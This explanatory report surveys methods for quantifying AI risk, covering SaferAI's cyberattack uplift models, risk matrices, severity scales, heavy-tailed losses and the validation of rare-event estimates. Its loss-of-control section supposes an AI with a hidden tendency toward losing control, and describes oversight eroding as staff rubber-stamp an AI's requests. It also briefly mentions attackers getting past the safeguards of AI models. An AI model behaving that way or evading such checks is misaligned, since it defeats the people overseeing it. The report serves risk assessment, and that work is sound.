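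Murray and colleagues reply that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and that determined criminals can currently get past most safeguards. They add that a later version of the risk model could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If that probability were 20%, the risk from a particular AI would fall by 80%. This correction would be reasonable for a well-guarded commercial model, but not for one that anyone can download and modify.

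Jackson and colleagues mention two ways to model the contest between attackers and defenders: parameters that change over time, and simulations in which many attackers and defenders react to one another. Both need many more estimates than a static model. The alternative is to keep the models simple and replace them often, though workshop participants doubted that the field has enough money and people to keep up.

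With so many weak inputs, a detailed model can look more accurate than it is. Some participants doubted that the available data justify more detailed models, and favoured estimates to the nearest order of magnitude. SaferAI argues that publishing specific numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. This works well for people who read the assumptions, but not for a regulator who sees only a precise final figure.

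Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. Two models might put the yearly damage at $10 million and $100 million but rank two safeguards in the same order by how much damage they would prevent. A company with money for only one safeguard could use that ranking to choose between them, but not to decide whether the better one was worth $20 million. Both models might also be wrong in the same way if they relied on the same experts. Weather forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, but no AI risk model has that kind of record yet.

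### Other ways to build a risk model

Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors place each scenario on one of six levels of severity and one of nine levels of likelihood, rather than estimate an exact probability. The highest likelihood level covers chances of one in ten or higher, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. A fixed table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The method is much broader than SaferAI's and includes harm from an AI's mistakes as well as from its skills.

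The method summarises an assessment by reporting the highest risk level of any scenario, without adding the scenarios together. Wisakanto and colleagues want to prevent a few alarming results from disappearing into an average. For the same reason, if assessors still disagree after discussion, the method uses the highest estimate. Both choices are cautious, but taking the maximum across scenarios can also hide risk. With 100 independent scenarios of equal severity, each with a one in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is almost 10%, but the summary would show the same risk level as for a single scenario.

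The probability of a chain of events remains uncertain even when each step is given a probability band. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three is between one in a million and one in 1,000. An assessor who reports a narrower band for the whole chain needs a reason to think the steps are not all near the same end of their ranges.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, focuses on the attacker's costs. The researchers collected typical attacks and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage. According to Murray and colleagues, the researchers drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attacker's total resources. They then examined how much AI reduces the cost of the bottlenecks.

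Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 for one difficult stage and $5,000 for writing messages. An AI that writes the messages for free saves the attacker 5%. An AI that halves the cost of the difficult stage saves 30%, even if it looks less impressive in a demonstration. Comparing these savings is a good way to decide which abilities to test, and it would have helped correct early worries about AI-written phishing emails. But it assumes that cost is what holds attackers back. A cheaper attack causes more harm only if more people attempt it or existing attackers do it more often, so a cost estimate alone does not give a yearly loss.

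Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities to cost because probabilities apply to more kinds of risk. A measure of cost has to combine money, time and knowledge, and it is hard to put a dollar value on what a year of training is worth to a terrorist. They accept that cost can be a simpler measure of uplift, and they include it indirectly through the number of attempts.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, start from the decision a regulator or company has to make. They want to use a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a risk has crossed a limit. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows leading to it. When new evidence arrives, a computer updates the probabilities throughout the network.

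For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI can plan a complete attack. If it can, the chance that the risk is intolerable is 30%, and if it cannot, the chance is 5%. The probability of an intolerable risk is then 10%. Now suppose the AI passes a test passed by 90% of models with this ability and 10% of models without it. The probability that it has the ability rises to 69%, and the probability of an intolerable risk rises to 22%. A rule that required extra safeguards above 15% would now apply.

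SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but mainly to calculate the chance that a particular attack succeeds. Jackson and colleagues want a more general network that can include defences and combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion. When a limit is crossed, it can also be used to infer the most likely causes. Such a network needs many estimates. A variable that depends on five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so it is hard to use them to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Someone also has to decide what "intolerable" means, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a question for society rather than statistics.

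Luca Righetti, in work published by GovAI in 2025, estimated how particular test results would change the risk of bioterrorism. Murray and colleagues give the example of asking how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering students able to make a virus as complex as influenza. The estimate is clearly linked to something researchers can measure. But it covers one type of attacker and one route to harm, so it is of little use for judging the risk from organised groups or from AI's help to experts. It also depends on how many people with the ability would ever want to use it, which researchers cannot establish in a laboratory trial.

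A trial can test the first half of the question. In the Boston laboratory trial, a rough 95% range for AI's effect on the novices' success rate runs from a fall of ten percentage points to a rise of seven. This is evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not raise the success rate on those tasks by as much as ten points, though today's models are much more capable.

### Biological risk and loss of control

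Most of this work concerns cyberattacks because they offer the most data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes how analysts could apply SaferAI's method to biological risk. They would estimate the uplift at each stage of an attack, multiply the estimates together and run the same kind of simulation. But biologists have no record of attacks comparable to the decades of incident reports in cybersecurity, so nearly all the numbers would come from experts' judgements about events that have not happened. The paper recommends including specialists in biological weapons and biodefence, because someone who understands a laboratory test may know little about what a real attacker would do.

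Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk in recent years. For example, if attacks of a certain kind occur at a constant rate and none has happened in 20 years, the rate is unlikely to be above about one every seven years, because a higher rate would give less than a 5% chance of seeing none. But the limit applies to the years before capable AI, so it helps estimate the baseline risk but not the uplift from AI.

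Loss of control fits the method less well. It has no baseline, because the risk does not exist without the AI system, so all of it counts as uplift. It also has no established catalogue of steps like the one for cyberattacks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses two qualitative methods instead. Leveson's STPA searches for unsafe instructions within a system of controls. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method examines how small variations in ordinary work can add up to a dangerous situation without any single failure. For instance, staff might approve an AI's requests a little faster each month until nobody is really checking them. A model that multiplies the probabilities of separate steps could easily leave this out, because no step fails at any particular moment.

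Even the idea of an "attempt" is hard to apply to loss of control. Suppose an AI carries out 10 million tasks a year, and each has a one-in-10-million chance of ending in a loss of control. The formula gives an average of one incident a year. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 63%. But the same average could come from a 1% chance that the AI has a hidden tendency that causes a loss of control once in every 100,000 tasks. In that case, there is a 99% chance of no incidents that year and a 1% chance of about 100.

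## How can the severity of different harms be measured?

Severity is easiest to measure when analysts can count the harm, as they can with deaths or stolen money. Comparing different kinds of harm is much harder, because a single scale has to equate some amount of one with some amount of another. Two severity scales for AI differ by a factor of 100 in how much money they equate with a death. For harms to rights, such as discrimination, analysts can sometimes say which harm is worse, but not by how much.

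### Units of severity

Murray and colleagues count the harm from cyberattacks in US dollars, and they do not claim that their method suits harms that build up gradually, such as disruption of the labour market. Every common unit leaves something out:

| Unit | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 40 people die | Injury, poverty and loss of freedom |
| Money | Victims lose $5 million | Whether they could afford to lose it |
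| People affected | A breach exposes 2 million people's records | How badly each person suffers |
| Duration | A hospital has no computers for six days | How many patients suffer, and how much |
| Reversibility | Engineers can restore lost records from a backup | How large the harm is |

Some measures combine the number of people affected with how badly they are harmed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) does this with a scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which a harm is imperceptible, endurable or crushing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) mentions a finer scale that gives each affected person a number between 0 and 1, depending on how much their health has suffered. If 1 stands for death, 10,000 people at 0.1 count the same as 1,000 deaths. Including duration changes the comparison. If the 10,000 people recover after a year, they lose 1,000 years of healthy life in total, while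 the 1,000 who die lose 40,000 if each would have lived another 40 years.

Reversibility is harder to combine with the other units. *The Loss of Control Playbook* plots 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy. Economic impact is a reasonable proxy when people can pay to repair the damage. It has no clear meaning for human extinction, one of the threats in these scenarios, because nobody would be left to pay or be compensated.

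### Severity scales for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues define their six severity levels in both deaths and money, among other measures. Dividing the money by the deaths at each level shows how much money the scale treats as equal to one death:

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more | $10 million |
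| 3. Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more | $10 million |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more | $1 million |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more | $10 million |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more | $0.8 million |

The $40 billion threshold at level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion, which would fit the pattern. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would be at level 4 on the published scale, but at level 3 if the threshold were $400 billion. The scale also has an obvious error for unemployment, because it lists 12 million people out of work at level 4 but only 15,000 at level 5.

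The death thresholds come from multiplying consecutive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55, 89 and 144) and rounding. For example, 21 × 34 is about 700, and multiplying that by 55 gives about 40,000. Each level therefore covers a wider range than the one below. Level 2 covers a factor of 35, from 20 deaths to 700. Level 5 covers a factor of more than 140, so an epidemic that killed 4 million people would get the same rating as one that killed 400 million.

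*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who saw one another's answers and could revise their own. It used a five-level scale covering ten areas of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Equating the first two thresholds gives $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the usual figure on Wisakanto and colleagues' scale. California's SB 53, with its thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion, implies $20 million per victim.

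The low threshold of $100 billion makes the survey's main result hard to interpret. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. But $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output, so an expert could expect a catastrophe in this sense without expecting mass deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds at the same level may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. They add that small changes to the thresholds could move some risks above or below 10%.

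### What is wrong with risk matrices?

A risk matrix combines severity and likelihood without multiplying them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis should cover the full range of possible outcomes, usually in three to eight bands. Part of an invented matrix might look like this:

| | Loss of $1 million to $10 million | Loss of $10 million to $100 million |
|---|---|---|
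| Probability above 0.1 | High | Very high |
| Probability of 0.01 to 0.1 | Medium | High |

This matrix rates a 0.11 chance of losing $1.1 million as a "high" risk and a 0.09 chance of losing $9 million as a "medium" one. The expected losses are $121,000 and $810,000, so the "medium" risk has nearly seven times the expected loss. A company that dealt with its "high" risks first would leave the larger expected loss until later.

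Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that errors like this follow from the way matrices work. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, which uses a US military standard. A pipe that spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour is rated medium and one that spills ten pounds once a week is rated high, even though the small spills add up to more than 52 pounds a week.

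Risk matrices do worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, which is the usual pattern. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and "high" means above 0.5. A risk that is high on one axis and low on the other is "medium", and a risk that is low on both is "low". Suppose also that the two values always add up to 0.75. A medium risk might have values of 0.65 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.065, while a low risk with two values of 0.375 comes to 0.14. Every medium risk is then smaller than every low one. Choosing priorities at random would work better, which is why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

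Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested whether a risk matrix would rank risks wrongly, using Canadian data on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections were rarer, and risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 shared the "low" category. But the matrix produced a wrong ranking only after the researchers added artificial data points that fitted the pattern of the real ones. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

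Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix for AI can also rank risks in the wrong order. It gives an 11% chance of 700 deaths a risk level of 7 out of 9, and a 9% chance of 39,000 deaths a level of 6, even though the expected number of deaths is more than 45 times higher in the second case. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. This is reasonable when the inputs are very uncertain, since a sevenfold error matters little if experts' estimates differ by a factor of 200, as they did for AI-related epidemics. In such cases the matrix can still separate trivial risks from enormous ones, but it should not be used to rank risks in neighbouring cells.

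People also disagree about where a risk belongs on a matrix. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, cites research in which individuals rated hazards very differently. It recommends defining each output level unambiguously, preferably in numbers. Companies that report AI risks on a matrix could also publish the probability and loss behind each rating, so that readers can check the ranking.

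### Heavy-tailed losses

Expected loss avoids the ranking errors of a risk matrix, but it can hide how bad the worst outcomes are. Losses have a heavy tail when rare, extreme ones make up much of the total. In Japan's 2026 data breaches, for example, six incidents accounted for at least 23% of the exposed records.

Two invented types of cyberattack show the difference. Both cost $11 million on average, and *x* is the loss in millions of dollars:

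```
Thin tail:   P(loss > x) = e^(−x ÷ 11)
Heavy tail:  P(loss > x) = (1 ÷ x)^1.1     (for x of 1 or more)
```

| | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $11 million | $11 million |
| Chance that an attack costs over $10 million | 40% | 8% |
| Chance that it costs over $100 million | 1 in 8,900 | 1 in 160 |
| Chance that it costs over $1 billion | Practically zero | 1 in 2,000 |
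| Loss that only 1% of attacks exceed | $51 million | $66 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of attacks | $62 million | $724 million |

Most heavy-tailed attacks are milder than most thin-tailed ones, so an analyst who looked only at ordinary cases would probably worry about the wrong type. The last two rows show what financial firms call value at risk and conditional value at risk, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the ways to summarise a distribution of losses. Value at risk is nearly the same for the two types of attack here, but conditional value at risk differs by a factor of nearly 12.

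An average of past losses can also be badly misleading. In the heavy-tailed example, half the damage in the long run comes from the one attack in 2,000 that costs more than $1 billion. A record of 100 attacks has a 95% chance of including none that large. If it includes none, the recorded average will typically be no more than about $5.5 million, half the true average.

Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates total risk when losses have heavy tails, because the experts' ranges cover only the average loss. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately. In the example, one estimate, based on the records, could cover attacks that cost less than $1 billion, and a second could cover the frequency and cost of larger attacks. The second would rest mostly on judgement, because the records contain almost no attacks of that size.

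### Harms that resist a common unit

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) discusses why harms to rights are hard to measure. A loss of privacy may leave no visible evidence, because the harm can consist of fear of future misuse or of choices that people no longer feel free to make. The same interference can matter more to one person than to another. An AI system may also affect millions of people in ways that nobody traces.

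The severity of discrimination also depends on how widely a biased system is used. An applicant rejected by one employer's biased recruitment software can apply elsewhere, but if most employers use the same model, it may reject that applicant everywhere. Adding up the harm from each rejection would miss that one person has lost access to a whole profession. Erosion of trust is even harder to measure, since there may be no identifiable victim or event.

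Some legal scholars go further and argue that putting a value on a fundamental right is contradictory. On this view, rights are limits on what companies and governments may do to people. If a right had a price, a company that could pay it would have reason to think it may violate the right. In 2021, the European Commission took the narrower position that the AI Act's impact on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money.

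However, courts sometimes award money for violations of rights. Gasiola and colleagues mention an EU court that ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. The award compensated one person, and using it as a general price leads to strange results. For a million people, the total would be €400 million. An assessor who valued each death at about $10 million would then have to treat the transfer of their data as roughly as bad as 40 deaths, a comparison the court never made.

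Harms can be ranked without putting a price on them. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that judges' decisions can reveal a ranking, such as when a court decides that data protection outweighs a firm's freedom to do business in a particular case.

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) instead rank categories of harm using incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies in which people have labelled the harms. They order the types of harm by severity without assigning a value to each, then calculate how concentrated the harms are using a version of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. They prefer ranks because numerical severity scores are often arbitrary, and they cite evidence that editors of the AI Incident Database gave the same incident different ratings. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated,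 and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need the most urgent attention. The order of the categories remained stable when they added errors to the labels or changed the severity order.

Stability is useful, but ranks discard the size of the gaps between harms. On ranked data, Vei and colleagues' measure is a rescaled version of the Criticality Index, an older measure based on average ranks. Suppose one type of harm has nine incidents at level 1 and one at level 4, an average of 1.3, while another has ten at level 2. The second type has the higher average rank, whether the level 4 incident killed one person or 10,000. A ranking of past incidents also gives little information about harms that have not yet occurred.

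### Severity first, probability second

Gasiola and colleagues propose judging severity before probability. A regulator first decides whether a harm is severe enough to pass a threshold, and only then estimates how likely it is. This requires ranking harms and setting a cut-off, but not assigning them a monetary value. It also prevents a very low probability from making an extreme harm look minor, as can happen when an analyst multiplies severity by probability.

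They argue that the AI Act already works roughly like this. It generally bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places because they interfere so severely with rights, regardless of how likely the harm is. The list of high-risk uses also starts from severity, and a company can then argue that its system poses no significant risk. But lawmakers also weighed the purpose of a system, since the Act bans software that infers workers' emotions except when it is used for medical or safety reasons.

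The proposal reasonably answers the objection that rights have no price, but a regulator who judges each incident separately will discard small harms that happen constantly. Gasiola and colleagues themselves give the example of social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly. To catch such harms, the regulator would have to judge severity across everyone affected.

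Severity-first sorting is also less useful for general-purpose AI than for a product with one purpose. An analyst can write a scenario with a million deaths for almost any highly capable model, so nearly all of these models would pass the severity threshold. Analysts would still need to estimate probabilities to tell them apart.

Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose definitions that make their systems look safe. If one conversation in a million causes serious harm, a company can truthfully report a probability of 0.0001% per conversation. But with 100 million conversations a year, about 100 people would be seriously harmed. A company could also collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. Judging severity first would not remove the incentive, because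 a company could still gain by understating how severe a harm is.

### Should one unacceptable risk decide the matter?

A company has to make one decision about releasing a model that may pose dozens of different risks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies' safety frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and do not explain how to combine them. A weighted sum is a simple way to combine them, but choosing the weights again requires judging how bad one harm is compared with another. A matrix does not help either, because nobody can say how many "low" risks equal a "medium" one.

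Established risk management sometimes allows one risk to increase if risk elsewhere falls by at least as much. This makes sense for a railway that accepts slightly slower signals because better brakes will save more lives among the same passengers. Such a trade-off is much harder to defend for an AI model that prevents $3 billion of fraud but makes an epidemic more likely, because the harms are different and fall on different people.

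Wisakanto and colleagues' method reports the highest risk level and also lets assessors group scenarios under six headings, including failure of critical infrastructure, breakdown of government and damage to public health. A regulator can then see whether a model scores well under one heading and badly under another, but still needs a rule for turning this profile into a decision.

The strictest rule is that any single unacceptable risk blocks the release. This stops a company from using low risks in one area to excuse a high risk in another, and nobody has to compare discrimination with deaths. However, a model can meet every separate limit and still be too dangerous overall, because small risks add up. For harms measured in the same unit, a limit on their total would catch such a model.

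If a single unacceptable risk is enough to block a release, false alarms also become more likely as the list of risks grows. Suppose a model is acceptable on all 24 of the risks in Saeri and colleagues' survey, but each assessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding a risk unacceptable. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 71%. This is less of a problem if the company responds to an unacceptable result by improving safeguards and reassessing the risk, as standard risk management requires, and abandons the model only if the risk remains too high.

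## What would validate an estimate of an event that has never happened?

Analysts cannot check an estimated probability of an AI catastrophe against past cases, because there are none. They can still test parts of the estimate, such as the chain of events it assumes, the judgement of the people who supplied the numbers, and its predictions about smaller events. These tests can expose a bad estimate, but an estimate of a very small probability could pass them all and still be wrong. Researchers have tried only a few of these tests on AI risk models, mostly on a small scale.

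### Why waiting for outcomes fails

Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records. Jackson and colleagues use this example to show what AI risk modelling lacks. Only outcomes could show that a risk model is accurate, but the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes. The experts at their workshop did not solve this problem.

Years without a catastrophe provide surprisingly little evidence. If catastrophes happen at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−λt). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is:

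```
e^(−λt) = 0.05,  so  λ = 3.0 ÷ t
```

Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, four years without an AI catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. Confirming with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators can collect 400 reactor-years of experience in one year from 400 reactors, but there is only one world in which to observe a global catastrophe. These calculations also assume that the rate stays the same, which is hard to defend when AI models improve every few months.

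A single catastrophe would be much more informative than a decade without one. Suppose an official considers yearly catastrophe probabilities of 1% and 0.01% equally plausible. Ten years without a catastrophe would raise the official's confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only about 52%. A catastrophe in the first year would reduce that confidence from 50% to about 1%.

### Expert review and planted errors

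The simplest alternative is to ask specialists whether the steps in a scenario make sense. If they find no fault, the scenario probably has no obvious gap or impossible step. Their approval is weaker evidence that the probabilities are right, and it can't rule out a route to harm that nobody has thought of.

SaferAI did this for its nine cyberattack models. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list of scenarios, and one expert reviewed the full baseline for each model. The researchers typically accepted the reviewers' suggested changes. However, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people who receive a finished model may be drawn towards its numbers. A more expensive method would be to have several experts build their own models and then reconcile them.

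SaferAI's test of one reviewer, who objected to all three planted errors among 12 probabilities, used the model of ransomware attacks on small firms. Murray and colleagues publish the reviewer's comments:

| Step of the attack | Original estimate | Planted estimate | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the firm's computers | 50% | 85% | "probably a little high", maybe 60% |
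| Gaining administrator-level control | 70% | 90% | "a little high, too" |
| Collecting the firm's confidential files | 90% | 25% | Would not expect "a significant blocker" |

Each comment pointed back towards the original estimate, but two were mild. Together, the two inflated numbers would have multiplied the calculated success rate of an attack by about 2.2. A reviewer who calls each of them "a little high" has noticed the errors but hasn't conveyed how much they matter.

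The researchers had also warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values. They do not report how many of the nine genuine estimates the reviewer objected to. That number matters because someone who picked three of the 12 estimates at random would have only a one in 220 chance of finding all the planted ones, while someone who objected to eight at random would find all three about a quarter of the time.

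Even without that problem, three successes by one person prove very little. A reviewer who notices only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. The experiment covered one scenario and tested only the probabilities without AI, which are easier to judge than the effect of AI. SaferAI had also marked its sources for the three original estimates as weak, so a reviewer who agreed with those estimates was not necessarily right.

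A larger version would be easy to design. Several reviewers could look for 60 planted errors of different sizes, while the researchers counted objections to unaltered estimates. If the reviewers found 54 of the 60, the 95% interval for their detection rate would be roughly 80% to 95%.

### Do independent assessments agree?

Several teams can assess the same AI system from the same evidence without seeing one another's work. If their estimates are close, the method is repeatable. If two estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one must be wrong by a factor of ten or more, whatever the true risk is.

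Nuclear engineers ran exercises of this kind in the 1980s, and their estimates of human error differed by orders of magnitude. Jackson and colleagues' review of AI risk modelling describes no equivalent for AI. The closest evidence comes from SaferAI's tests, in which Murray and colleagues report that simulated experts closely matched one of two groups of human experts. If the human groups disagree, this match is only weak support for either group's estimates.

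An AI version of the nuclear exercises could have two rounds. In the first, each team would draw up its own chain of events and estimate the probabilities. In the second, every team would use the same chain. If the estimates moved much closer together, the disagreement came mainly from the choice of steps. Otherwise, it came mainly from the probabilities the teams assigned.

Analysts can also compare models that make different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement should increase confidence and that disagreement helps identify the assumptions that matter most. But the value of agreement depends on whether the models could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of three models has an 80% chance of identifying the better of two safeguards, and all three give the same answer. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³),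 or 98%. If all three rely on the same experts and always make the same mistakes, the probability is still 80%.

In one comparison by SaferAI, human and simulated experts' estimates of the increase in ransomware risk sometimes differed by a factor of more than ten. At least one set of estimates therefore has a serious problem, but the comparison doesn't show which set is closer to the truth.

### Calibration on smaller questions

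Many of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe happen often enough to count, even if the catastrophe itself never happens. Analysts can ask the people who supply a risk model's probabilities to forecast outcomes that will soon be known, such as whether an AI will complete a particular hacking task or whether a newly published software flaw will lead to a break-in within a month.

The number of questions needed depends on how small the probabilities are. Suppose an expert gives many events a 1% chance, but 5% of such events actually happen. An analyst wants evidence of 20 to 1, meaning that the observed results are 20 times as likely if the true rate is 5% as they are if it is 1%. An event that happens favours the 5% rate by 5 to 1. An event that does not happen favours the 1% rate very slightly, by 0.99 to 0.95. Taking logarithms lets the analyst add up the evidence:

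```
Average evidence per question if the true rate is 5%:

  0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99) = 0.0413

Questions needed for an average of 20 to 1:

  ln(20) ÷ 0.0413 = 73 (rounded up)
```

This is an average, so 73 questions will not always be enough. If four of the 73 events happen, the evidence for the 5% rate is about 36 to 1, but if three happen, it is only 7 to 1. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of four or more events, and so of reaching 20 to 1, is about 50%. With 200 questions, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 rises to about 88%.

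The questions also have to be independent. If they come in groups of five, each about a single software flaw, and all five in a group always have the same answer, the analyst needs 365 questions to get as much information as 73 independent ones would give. Testing smaller probabilities also takes more questions. Detecting that a claimed rate of 0.1% is really 0.5% takes about 740, and for rates near one in a million the number is impractically large.

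An expert who passes this test is probably not badly overconfident about events of that type and frequency, but the test does not show that the same person can judge an epidemic or a loss of control. Small errors in the steps can also multiply into a large one. If the estimates for six steps are each 1.5 times too low, which a short calibration test could easily miss, the estimate for the whole chain is more than 11 times too low.

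For AI, researchers have done only the easier part. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored specialists and superforecasters on questions about AI progress, such as test scores, but not on the steps of an attack. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises before they estimated the effects of AI on cybercrime. The exercises may have improved their answers, but the researchers had no true values for scoring the estimates used in the risk model.

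### Backtests and predictions made in advance

In a backtest, analysts build a model with data up to a certain date and check whether it predicts what happened next. The test is fair only if the analysts did not have the later data. Passing it shows that the model can predict ordinary changes in familiar harms, but the model might still fail when a new AI system changes how criminals work.

Jackson and colleagues say that backtesting is difficult even where records exist, because different sources report very different amounts of damage. Backtesting expert judgement is also difficult because experts can't forget last year's attacks, and a language model used in their place may have been trained on reports of them. SaferAI told its simulated experts to assume that the date was June 2025. That instruction would not remove later information from a newer model, so a backtest using such a model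 could greatly overstate the method's accuracy.

Registering predictions before the results exist avoids this problem. Murray and colleagues plan to predict the results of cybersecurity uplift trials in advance, and expect the trials to be the least noisy evidence they will have. Suppose a risk model implies that AI raises an attacker's chance of getting into a network from 30% to 50%. Researchers would publish that prediction, run a trial in which some participants have AI, and compare the results with the prediction before using them to update the model.

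The trial has to be large enough to show that the prediction is wrong, if it is. With 20 people per group, an observed rise of 20 percentage points would have a 95% interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 50. That result would be consistent with both the prediction and AI making no difference. About 90 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 50%.

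A successful prediction would support the model's estimate for that step and that type of person. It would provide no evidence about how many criminals exist, how often they attack or how much damage they do. Trials also cannot test some attackers. Murray and colleagues give the example of a state's best hackers carrying out espionage.

Forecasters have already attempted a biological version of this test. For the Boston laboratory trial, virologists forecast a success rate among novices with AI that was nearly eight times too high. The forecast came from experts rather than a risk model, but an analyst who had used it as an input to such a model would have learned that the input was badly wrong.

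### Could the attacks of 2026 test the cyber models?

SaferAI published its nine cyberattack models in December 2025, so its researchers could not have adjusted them to fit the attacks of 2026. Those attacks could in principle provide a fair test, but the published data are not detailed enough. The models' results are also not predictions for 2026; Murray and colleagues call them "illustrative" and warn against treating them as a forecast.

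One obstacle is that the scenarios are very specific. The model of ransomware attacks on small firms covers criminal groups of about ten people. Their targets have 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The criminals enter through a flaw in software that faces the internet, then both steal the firm's data and lock its files. To estimate how many such groups exist without AI, the researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", which are individuals and groups that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, and narrowed them down:

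| Affiliates remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| All affiliates | 700 |
| Groups of about ten people | 200 |
| Those that attack firms of this size | 80 |
| Those that both steal data and lock files | 32 |
| Those that enter through a software flaw | 10 |

Anyone scoring the model would have to sort real criminals the same way. Japan's count of data breaches in 2026 and the British warning about AI-assisted attacks are much too broad for this. The sorting is also uncertain, since SaferAI's sources disagreed about how many criminals both steal data and lock files. The researchers used 40% because it was the most directly usable figure.

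Counting attempts is even harder. SaferAI estimates that a group without AI most likely makes 200 attempts a year. The records of LockBit, once a leading ransomware supplier, suggest only about three victims per affiliate per year, presumably because they leave out failed attacks. Another source counted 493 million attempts worldwide in 2022, which the researchers converted to 160,000 a year per criminal. These figures clearly rest on different definitions of an "attempt", so an analyst who checked a model against the wrong figure could reject a good model or approve a bad one.

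SaferAI also used the victim records to help set its estimate of attempts, so the same records can't provide an independent test of it.

The ranges are so wide that an actual count might do little to test the estimates. The researchers' low estimates are one group making 75 attempts, and their high estimates are 40 groups making 500 attempts each. That gives a range of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year, so annual counts of 100 and 15,000 would both fall within it.

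A proper comparison would need several kinds of information that the published figures for 2026 do not provide:

- the number of attacks of each type, including failed ones
- which AI models the attackers used, and whether they had got past the safeguards
- how much firms had improved their defences since the baseline period
- a predicted range for a single year's losses, since SaferAI's ranges cover only uncertainty about the average

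A narrower test may be possible. Murray and colleagues say that one of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, and they expect security companies to be able to see it. Firms that face huge numbers of attacks, such as Google and Microsoft, might also notice changes in the success rate of a particular step in an attack. However, AI models and attack numbers are changing at the same time, so it is difficult to work out what caused a rise. The researchers recommend recording what the best freely downloadable models and the best closed models can do at each date. A fair test would also need a predicted number, a deadline and a named source of data.

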